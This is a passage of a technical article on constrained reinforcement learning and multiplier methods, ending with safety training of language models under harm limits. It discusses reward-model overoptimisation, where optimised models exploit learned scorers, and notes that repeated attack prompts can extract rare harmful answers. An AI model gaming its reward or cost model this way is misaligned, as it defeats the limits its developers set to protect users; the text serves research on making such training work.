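| 20 | +8.6% | 23 | 60 |
| 50 | +8.8% | 45 | 141 |
| 100 | +6.6% | 60 | 245 |
| 200 | −1.6% | 101 | 420 |
| 400 | −8.2% | 200 | 752 |
| 800 | −12.4% | 466 | 1,968 |

With 100 customers, the heuristic took about 320 times as long as the network to reach the network's final value. But the heuristic then found better solutions, so the network had missed some improving routes. The true gaps are at least as large as those in the table, because the heuristic may have missed routes too. On the larger problems, the time limit held the heuristic back, so the negative numbers show only that the network is better when time is short, and it may still have been far from the optimum.

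In a minimisation problem, a master problem with missing columns gives a value at or above the optimum of the full linear programme. Abouelrous and colleagues nevertheless describe some of the network's values as lower bounds. A tree search that used them that way could discard the branch containing the best solution.

They also tested the network on 56 standard problems that differ from its training data. On these problems, the network may find no improving routes even when some exist, so they called the heuristic whenever the network failed, then went back to the network. This combination beat the heuristic alone on 32 of the 56 problems. Replacing the heuristic with an exact algorithm would restore the certificate.

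Deep reinforcement learning has no exact algorithm to call. The check itself is easy to write down. Let V(s) be an estimate of the highest future penalised reward from state s. If

> V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state and action, no policy can earn more than the average of V over the starting states. If the inequality fails by at most δ, adding δ/(1 − γ) to V repairs it. With γ = 0.99, a failure of 0.01 loosens the bound by 1. A computer can check the inequality in a thousand states, but not for every image that a robot's camera might record. Checking a sample of images says nothing certain about the rest, and neither does training again from different starting weights.

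The lower bound still holds if the mixture's reward and cost are measured correctly, because the team then has a policy that meets the limit, even if the search missed better ones.

### When the measured costs are wrong

A mismeasured cost may still lead to the right multiplier. Nedić and Bertsekas, in *The effect of deterministic noise in subgradient methods*, show that bounded errors usually leave the subgradient method within some distance of the optimal value. The method can still reach the exact optimum if the errors are small enough and the function has a sharp minimum, like the kink in the robot's dual function. *Faster Subgradient Methods for Functions with Hölderian Growth* (2017) shows that if the function rises from its minimum at a rate of at least c, which is 4 for the robot, the method still reaches the optimum with any subgradient error below c, though it converges more slowly.

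Suppose the coordinator's test simulator misses some collisions and measures Fast's cost as 5 instead of 8, while training still penalises every collision. The error of 3 is within the tolerance. The multiplier rises by one step size each time training returns Fast and falls by four each time it returns Slow. With shrinking steps, it still settles at the correct value of 0.75, but training has to return Fast four times as often as Slow to keep it there. The mixture's measured average cost is then 4, which meets the limit, but its true average cost is 6.4, which is 60% over.

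More data would not fix a faulty simulator, but it does reduce sampling error. If the team tests a policy in n independent episodes, each with a cost between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true expected cost exceeds the measured average by more than

> H √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at most δ. For H = 8 and δ = 5%, an error of at most 0.4 requires about 600 episodes. To rely on the measurements of 1,000 policies at once, the team has to divide δ by 1,000, which raises the number only to about 2,000 episodes per policy.

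A neural network has too many possible settings to count in this way, so learning theory instead measures how flexible a class of models is. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) prove that if a class of models can be learned from samples without constraints, it can also be learned from samples with them. The learned model is probably close to the optimum and close to meeting the limits. Their practical method still needs nearly optimal training at each multiplier and a class rich enough to keep the duality gap small.

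A guarantee that a large network will come "close to meeting the limits" can also be too weak to be useful, because the bounds are loose when a model can fit its training data perfectly. This was the case for the image classifiers whose unfairness reappeared on new photographs.

### Recorded data that miss the best policy

If the team has only recorded behaviour, the number of records matters less than what they contain. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove a bound on both the lost reward and the violation of each limit. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, it is

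> (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) × κ/√n

where n is the number of recorded transitions and φ is the margin, in average cost per step, by which some policy meets every limit. The coverage ratio κ compares how often an optimal policy takes an action in a state with how often that pair appears in the data, and uses the worst case. If a manoeuvre makes up half of the optimal behaviour but only 1% of the data, κ is at least 50. The team then needs 2,500 times as much data as it would with a ratio of 1. If the manoeuvre never appears, there is no guarantee at all.

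The margin φ affects the guarantees through the multipliers, whose sum is at most 1/φ at the optimum. If no policy has a margin, Hong and Tewari suggest loosening the thresholds, but this may not be acceptable when a threshold is a safety limit.

Earlier methods, including the one Le and colleagues tested on the racing car, have to evaluate each policy they try, so the data must cover all of these policies. Hong and Tewari's algorithm needs data that cover only one optimal policy, because it searches for an occupancy measure close to the recorded data. The flow equations then become constraints with their own multipliers, and the correct multipliers are value functions.

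This creates a new way to fail, because an algorithm that can choose from only a few value functions may not penalise a table of numbers that breaks the flow equations. In a five-state example from the paper, the algorithm has both the correct value function and the correct occupancy measure available, but a table that no policy could produce ties with the correct one and leads to the wrong first action. The proof rules this out by assuming that the algorithm can represent every policy's value function, which nobody can check for a neural network. The algorithm also returns a policy drawn at random from all its rounds, so the guarantee again covers a mixture.

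### The optimizer's curse

When a team picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the option usually ranks first partly by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

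When the team selects policies using a cost limit, it tends to select those whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose the robot team has a limit of 4 and 100 checkpoints, each with a true cost of 5 and a reward of 7.75, and the errors in measured cost have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each checkpoint has only a 2.3% chance of a measured cost below 4, but if the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. The team would then prefer that checkpoint to a mixture whose true cost meets the limit and which earns 7.

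The master problem in column generation has the same bias because it is also an optimiser. Suppose it contains Slow and ten checkpoints that behave exactly like Fast, with the same measurement error as before. Of the ten, it gives weight to the one with the lowest measured cost, which is about 7.2 on average. The mixture then uses this checkpoint about 55% of the time, and the mixture's true cost is about 4.4. Saving more checkpoints gives the master problem more columns to choose from but also increases the bias. With 100 checkpoints like Fast, the mixture's true cost is about 4.7.

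A test on new episodes removes the bias, because those episodes played no part in the choice. If the team keeps choosing new mixtures until one passes the test, the bias returns. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value the team expected before measuring. If the true costs vary about as much as the errors do, the estimate should move halfway.

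The problem is harder to avoid when a neural network predicts the cost, because training steers the policy towards actions whose cost the network underestimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods trained on old experience significantly underestimated costs and therefore exceeded their cost limits. Deliberately estimating costs on the high side reduced the violations, but it can also lower the reward.

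Learned reward models show the same effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models on labels from a much larger one, which stood in for the true reward. As they optimised language-model answers against a small reward model, its score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. A model that predicts harm has the same weakness, and its errors may let the trained system exceed a limit on harm.

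### When no policy meets every limit

Suppose Slow's cost is 1 and the limit is 0, as in the example of a feasibility cut. Every policy exceeds the limit by at least 1, so with a step of 0.1 the multiplier λ rises by at least 0.1 in every round. Once λ is above 0.86, training always returns Slow, the policy that comes closest to meeting the limit. As λ keeps growing, the reward becomes negligible in the training signal.

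When there are several limits, a large multiplier no longer makes one policy the obvious choice. *Ergodic, primal convergence in dual subgradient schemes for convex programming, II* (Strömberg, Önnheim and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens to the averaged solutions. Its example amounts to mixing four candidates, of which only two matter in the end. Negative numbers in the table mean slack.

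| | Violation of limit 1 | Violation of limit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | −1 |
| Policy B | −1 | 3 |
| 70% A and 30% B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

No mixture of the two policies meets both limits, because the first requires at least 50% of B and the second allows at most 25%. The subgradient method settles on 30% of B, which minimizes the sum of the squared violations and leaves violations of 0.4 and 0.2. Each multiplier is roughly the sum of its limit's violations so far, weighted by the step sizes, so the two multipliers grow in a ratio of 2 to 1. With weights of 2 and 1, both policies have a weighted violation of 1, so training keeps switching between them.

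The same weights prove that the limits are incompatible. The other two candidates each have a weighted violation of 3, so every mixture has a weighted violation of at least 1. Meeting both limits would require a weighted violation of zero or less.

The averages converge to the smallest total violation if the steps shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. In a linear programme with exactly solved subproblems, they also converge to the best objective value among the solutions with that violation. This result applies to mixtures in a small CMDP, but not to the last policy, which is A or B and breaks one limit by much more than the average does. Proving that the limits are incompatible also requires an exact oracle. If training cannot find a policy that meets both limits, the multipliers grow in the same way whether or not such a policy exists.

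The compromise also depends on the units. Multiplying the first limit and its cost by four leaves the requirement unchanged but raises B's share from 30% to 45%. In the original units, the violations are then 0.1 and 0.8. A team that switches from hours to minutes could therefore change which limit the policy violates most.

### Finding the smallest change to the limits

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) treats the problem as a search for a point that lies in both of two sets. The first set contains all the occupancy measures that policies can produce, and the second contains all the tables of numbers that meet the limits. Each round solves a decision process with a quadratic penalty for moving away from a reference point. It then projects a combination of the solution and the reference point onto the second set, and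 uses the difference between the projection and the solution to update the reference point.

If the sets don't intersect, the reference point diverges, but its change per round converges to the smallest shift that would make the sets intersect. For linear limits, the occupancy measure converges to the best one under the shifted limits. Changing a limit's units doesn't affect this result, because both sets stay the same. The method reports that the limits are incompatible when the occupancy measure has almost stopped changing but still violates them.

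In one test by Grontas and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid of 625 cells, 45 of them blocked by obstacles, and has a 5% chance at each step of slipping to a random neighbouring cell. Collisions and path length each have a limit. At a collision limit of 0.0002, the agent reached its destination by a longer, safer route. At 0.00002, the limits were incompatible, and the agent mostly avoided obstacles. When they also tightened the path limit, the policy appeared to randomise between a risky route to the destination and wandering around a safe part of the grid.

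The method requires a finite decision process with known transition probabilities. It allows approximate solutions in each round, but the proof holds only if the errors over all rounds add up to a finite total. A training method that is off by the same amount every time does not satisfy this condition.

### Putting a price on relaxing a limit

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer decide how to compromise. The algorithm chooses both a policy and an amount u by which to relax each limit, and the designer sets a price for relaxing it. With one limit and a quadratic price, the problem is

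> maximise R − αu²
>
> subject to C ≤ L + u

At the optimum, the multiplier equals 2αu, the marginal penalty for raising the limit by u. If α is 1, the original limit is 0, and Slow's cost is 1, then the algorithm raises the limit to 1 and returns Slow, and the multiplier stops at 2 instead of growing forever.

Relaxing the limits enough always lets some policy satisfy them with slack, so the Slater condition is easy to meet and the optimal multipliers stay bounded. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro prove that one algorithm's average reward shortfall and violation fall as 1/√T over T rounds. An optimistic version takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring its last policy within ε of the optimum, if all optimal policies share the same state-visitation frequencies. Both guarantees apply to violations of the relaxed limits, not the original ones.

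The algorithm also relaxes limits that a policy could have met. In the original robot problem, allowing one more unit of cost raises the reward by 0.75, so with α = 1 the algorithm raises the limit from 4 to 4.375. The regularisation that pulls the multiplier towards zero also loosens the limit, but here the extra violation is intended. A higher α reduces the violation, but choosing α brings back much of the difficulty of tuning a penalty.

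In one experiment, a robot was required to spend more time in two areas than was possible, while maximising its time in a third. Without relaxation, the same optimistic algorithm produced a policy that ignored the third area. The resilient version divided its time among all three and earned more reward, but only by relaxing the two requirements.

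## What have multipliers done in the safety training of language models?

Constrained training of language models usually sets helpfulness against harm. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A second network, the reward model, learns scores that predict these choices. If two answers' scores differ by d, people should prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A cost model learns to score harm in the same way. With a limit L on the expected cost, the problem is

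> maximise E[reward] − β × drift
>
> subject to E[cost] ≤ L

Drift measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Developers penalise drift partly because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on.

### The drift coefficient as a multiplier

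Training from human feedback used an adaptive multiplier before anyone added a limit on harm. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue texts in a given style and to summarise articles. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with very different amounts of drift. In some experiments they therefore set a target for the drift and adjusted β:

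> β ← β × (1 + 0.1e)

Here e is the relative amount by which drift exceeds the target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 8 and the drift is 12, the 50% excess is clipped to 20%, and β rises by 2%. This is a multiplier update for a limit on drift. Like the multiplicative-weights method, it rescales β instead of adding to it, so β never becomes negative.

This multiplier can also adjust too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, a 2023 paper on a more stable training method, PPO with an adaptive coefficient began to lose reward midway through a run, after the model had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. A fixed coefficient avoids the lag but needs tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results,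 and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on harm. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A full reply to a question about becoming a serial killer, for example, may be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Separating the rankings raised agreement between workers from 62% to 69% for helpfulness and to 67% for safety.

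The safety labels also give the cost score a meaningful zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well but could change whether the language model meets its limit. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

During training, PPO updates the language model while the coordinator updates λ:

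> ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C − L)

C is a moving average of the cost scores. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 8%. At λ = 0.1, the same violation raises it by only 0.8%, so a multiplier that fell while the model was safe is slow to rise again.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and ran the whole process three times. Each round used new answers, new labels, and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

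| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | α | Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

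Each round also added data and better-targeted prompts, so these numbers reflect more than the multiplier's effect. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 isolates that effect better. The very high and very low weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Dai and colleagues report that, as judged by GPT-4, these weights still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did. The comparison included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a well-tuned fixed weight might have come closer.

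### Limits on the reward

Constraints can also stop a model from over-optimising its reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text metrics stood in for human ratings. As training increased either reward, this average rose to a turning point, which Moskovitz and colleagues call a proxy point, and then fell.

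Their best method reverses the usual problem by minimising drift, subject to each reward reaching its proxy point exactly. The multipliers can be negative, so they can push a reward back down if it rises above that point. With the same number of preliminary tuning runs, this method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights. It also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

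The two rewards also had to be considered together, because they were correlated and their joint proxy points differed from those found for each reward separately. Finding these points requires some access to the true objective, which for a deployed model would mean repeated human evaluation.

### Solving the dual before training

With a drift penalty, the best policy at fixed multipliers is a reweighted version of the starting model, as in the earlier example with Fast, Slow and Medium. The same formula also gives the dual function. Take a single prompt and write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, r(y) for its reward and h(y) for L minus its cost. The reweighted policy is

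> π_λ(y) = π₀(y) × exp((r(y) + λh(y))/β) / Z(λ)

Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

> r(y) + λh(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z(λ)

Now substitute this into the penalised value of any policy π, which is the average of r + λh under π minus β times its drift from π₀. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

> β ln Z(λ) − β × (divergence of π from π_λ)

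A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π_λ and the dual function is β ln Z(λ), averaged over prompts.

Z(λ) is also the average of exp((r + λh)/β) over the starting model's answers. A team can sample these answers, score them once and then find the best multiplier on a laptop, without training anything. The dual function's curvature is the variance of h among answers to the same prompt, divided by β. This curvature is finite, so the function no longer has the kinks that caused the oscillation.

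For the robot, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the dual function is

> ln((e^(10 − 4λ) + e^(4 + 4λ) + e^6)/3)

Its minimum is still at λ = 0.75, where it equals 6.76. This is the reward of 6.84 found earlier for the reweighted policy, minus a drift of 0.08.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this into a two-stage method. They used Alpaca-7B to generate 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored the answers with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, and solved for the multiplier. They then trained the language model once on the combined score, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a reinforcement-learning loop. Another version needs no reward or cost model because it derives the scores from two models already trained on the separate preferences.

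Their method requires the average safety score to improve by a set amount over the starting model's. The scores' arbitrary zero doesn't affect this limit, because adding a constant to all scores changes both averages equally. They tried eight required improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4. The safety scores predicted from the stored answers closely matched those of the trained models, which nearly met the requirements. As judged by GPT-4, the method gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the alternatives they tested, including Safe RLHF's first model.

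The estimate of Z may be unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, a value used in these tests, an answer whose combined score is 1 point higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much, so the average over 128 answers may depend almost entirely on one or two of them.

### From formulas to trained networks

The formula covers every possible distribution over answers, but training can only reach those that the network can represent and the algorithm can find. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) therefore goes back to updating the multiplier between training runs, which requires several runs instead of one. In its experiments, the one-shot method fell short when the required improvement was small and overshot when it was large. The paper also shows theoretically that the iterative method can come close to the constrained optimum, with a remaining error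 that depends on how well the network can represent the required policies.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also adjusts the multiplier, but gets its information about helpfulness from a model already trained with standard DPO. It proves bounds on lost reward and constraint violations. Extending these bounds to a network's weights remains an open problem.

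*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes using the same duality to guide a model while it generates text, without changing its weights. Solving for the multiplier iteratively would take too long during generation, so the method approximates it.

### When the training algorithm cancels the multiplier

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that this division can cancel the multiplier.

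Suppose two answers to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities p of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − p − λp, where λ is the multiplier. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 at λ = 0, and 0 and −2 at λ = 4. But subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1 and −1 in both cases, so the training signal is the same. In Han's runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

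One remedy is to scale reward and cost separately before multiplying the cost by λ. Han takes this from an earlier method called Constrained GRPO, and *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for models that control robots. Another is to leave out the division.

Han also found that errors in the measured costs can distort the multipliers. The coordinator compares the scorer's average with the limit, but developers usually choose scorers for how well they rank answers. An open scorer ranked answers well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so a 10% limit in effect required a refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier kept rising even though the model wrongly refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing weakened the harm limit.

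The correction maps the scores to more accurate probabilities without changing their order, apart from ties. About 200 labelled answers per question reduced the bias to around 1 point. Han uses the corrected scores for the penalty and the multiplier update, and keeps the raw scores in the base reward, where small differences between answers are useful.

The tests used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, trained with limits of 10% each on harmful answers and wrong refusals. The table gives averages over three runs on new prompts, using 1,037 adversarial prompts to measure harm and 100 harmless ones to measure refusals.

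| Scaling | Scorer | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals | Final multipliers (harm, refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | None |
| Reward and cost separately | Uncorrected | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10, 2.42 |
| Reward and cost separately | Corrected | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92, 0.00 |
| None | No limits | 13.1% | 2.3% | None |
| None | Uncorrected | 11.9% | 1.3% | 2.96, 2.90 |
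| None | Corrected | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.48, 0.01 |

Correcting the scorer had a larger effect than adding the limits. It also slightly increased wrong refusals in this sample, though the rate stayed at or below 2% on a larger set of 400 harmless prompts. On HADES, a separate benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, the share of harmful answers fell from 28.9% with standard GRPO to 12.8%.

The limit was a poor predictor of the rate on new prompts. Standard GRPO was already below 10% without any limit. In another test with a corrected scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Stricter limits produced safer models, but the rate on new prompts still exceeded the 5% limit.

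### A safety test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that can reject the trained model. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay within the limit. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the prompts they set aside. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

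For example, suppose the limit is 0, the average cost in the test is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 3. With 1,000 answers, the 95% upper bound is about −0.04, so the model passes. With 500 answers and the same average, the bound is about 0.02, so the model fails.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe model stays below a level the developer chooses, and report good results on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. But "unsafe" here means that the cost model's average score is too high. The guarantee doesn't cover the cost model's mistakes or prompts unlike those in the test. Their cost model also learns only from comparisons, so its scores have no built-in boundary between safe and unsafe answers, whereas Safe RLHF's have one at zero. Retraining until a model passes the test on the same prompts would bring back the optimizer's curse.

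The experiments with harm limits by Dai, Huang, Chittepu, Han and their colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's papers from 2019 and 2022 describe how it controlled drift, a different constraint. These papers don't establish whether leading laboratories train their deployed models under explicit limits on harm, or how well such limits would work at the scale of those models.

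### Rare but severe harm

The most serious objection is that a limit on average harm permits rare but severe harm. Dai and colleagues first required that no answer have a cost above zero, but they replaced this with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every answer is safe. Under a limit of 0, a model could give answers with a cost of −3 in 80% of cases and 10 in the other 20%, since the average is −0.4. Lowering the limit to −3, as they did after the first round, restricts this further but does not rule it out.

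Learned cost scores make the problem worse because they reflect how consistently people rank two answers, not how much damage each would do. If 99.9% of people judge instructions for a biological weapon to be worse than an insult, the scores differ by only about 7, even though the harm could differ by a factor of millions.

Limiting the share of harmful answers, as Han does, at least prevents very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it treats all harmful answers alike. A team could set a separate, much lower limit for each of the most severe categories, with its own multiplier. In principle, a small multiplier is enough. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.07, the formula for π_λ makes an answer with a cost of 10 about 1,000 times less likely relative to an equally helpful answer with a cost of 0.

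Rare catastrophic answers are hard to find. If one answer in a million is catastrophic, a sample of 128,000, the size of Huang and colleagues' data set, has only a 12% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the estimated multiplier for that category will be zero. Testing has the same problem. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a team would need about three million independent test answers with no catastrophic ones among them.

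The average also depends on who is asking, because a malicious user can find prompts that work and reuse them. If a model gave harmful answers to 2.45% of attempts on every harmful prompt, independently each time, at least one of 28 attempts would succeed about half the time. From the second round, Dai and colleagues searched for dangerous prompts, which made the training data more like such attacks, but no multiplier can respond to a harm that never appears in the data. They also recommend checks before and after the model answers, which could block some harmful answers that training did not prevent.
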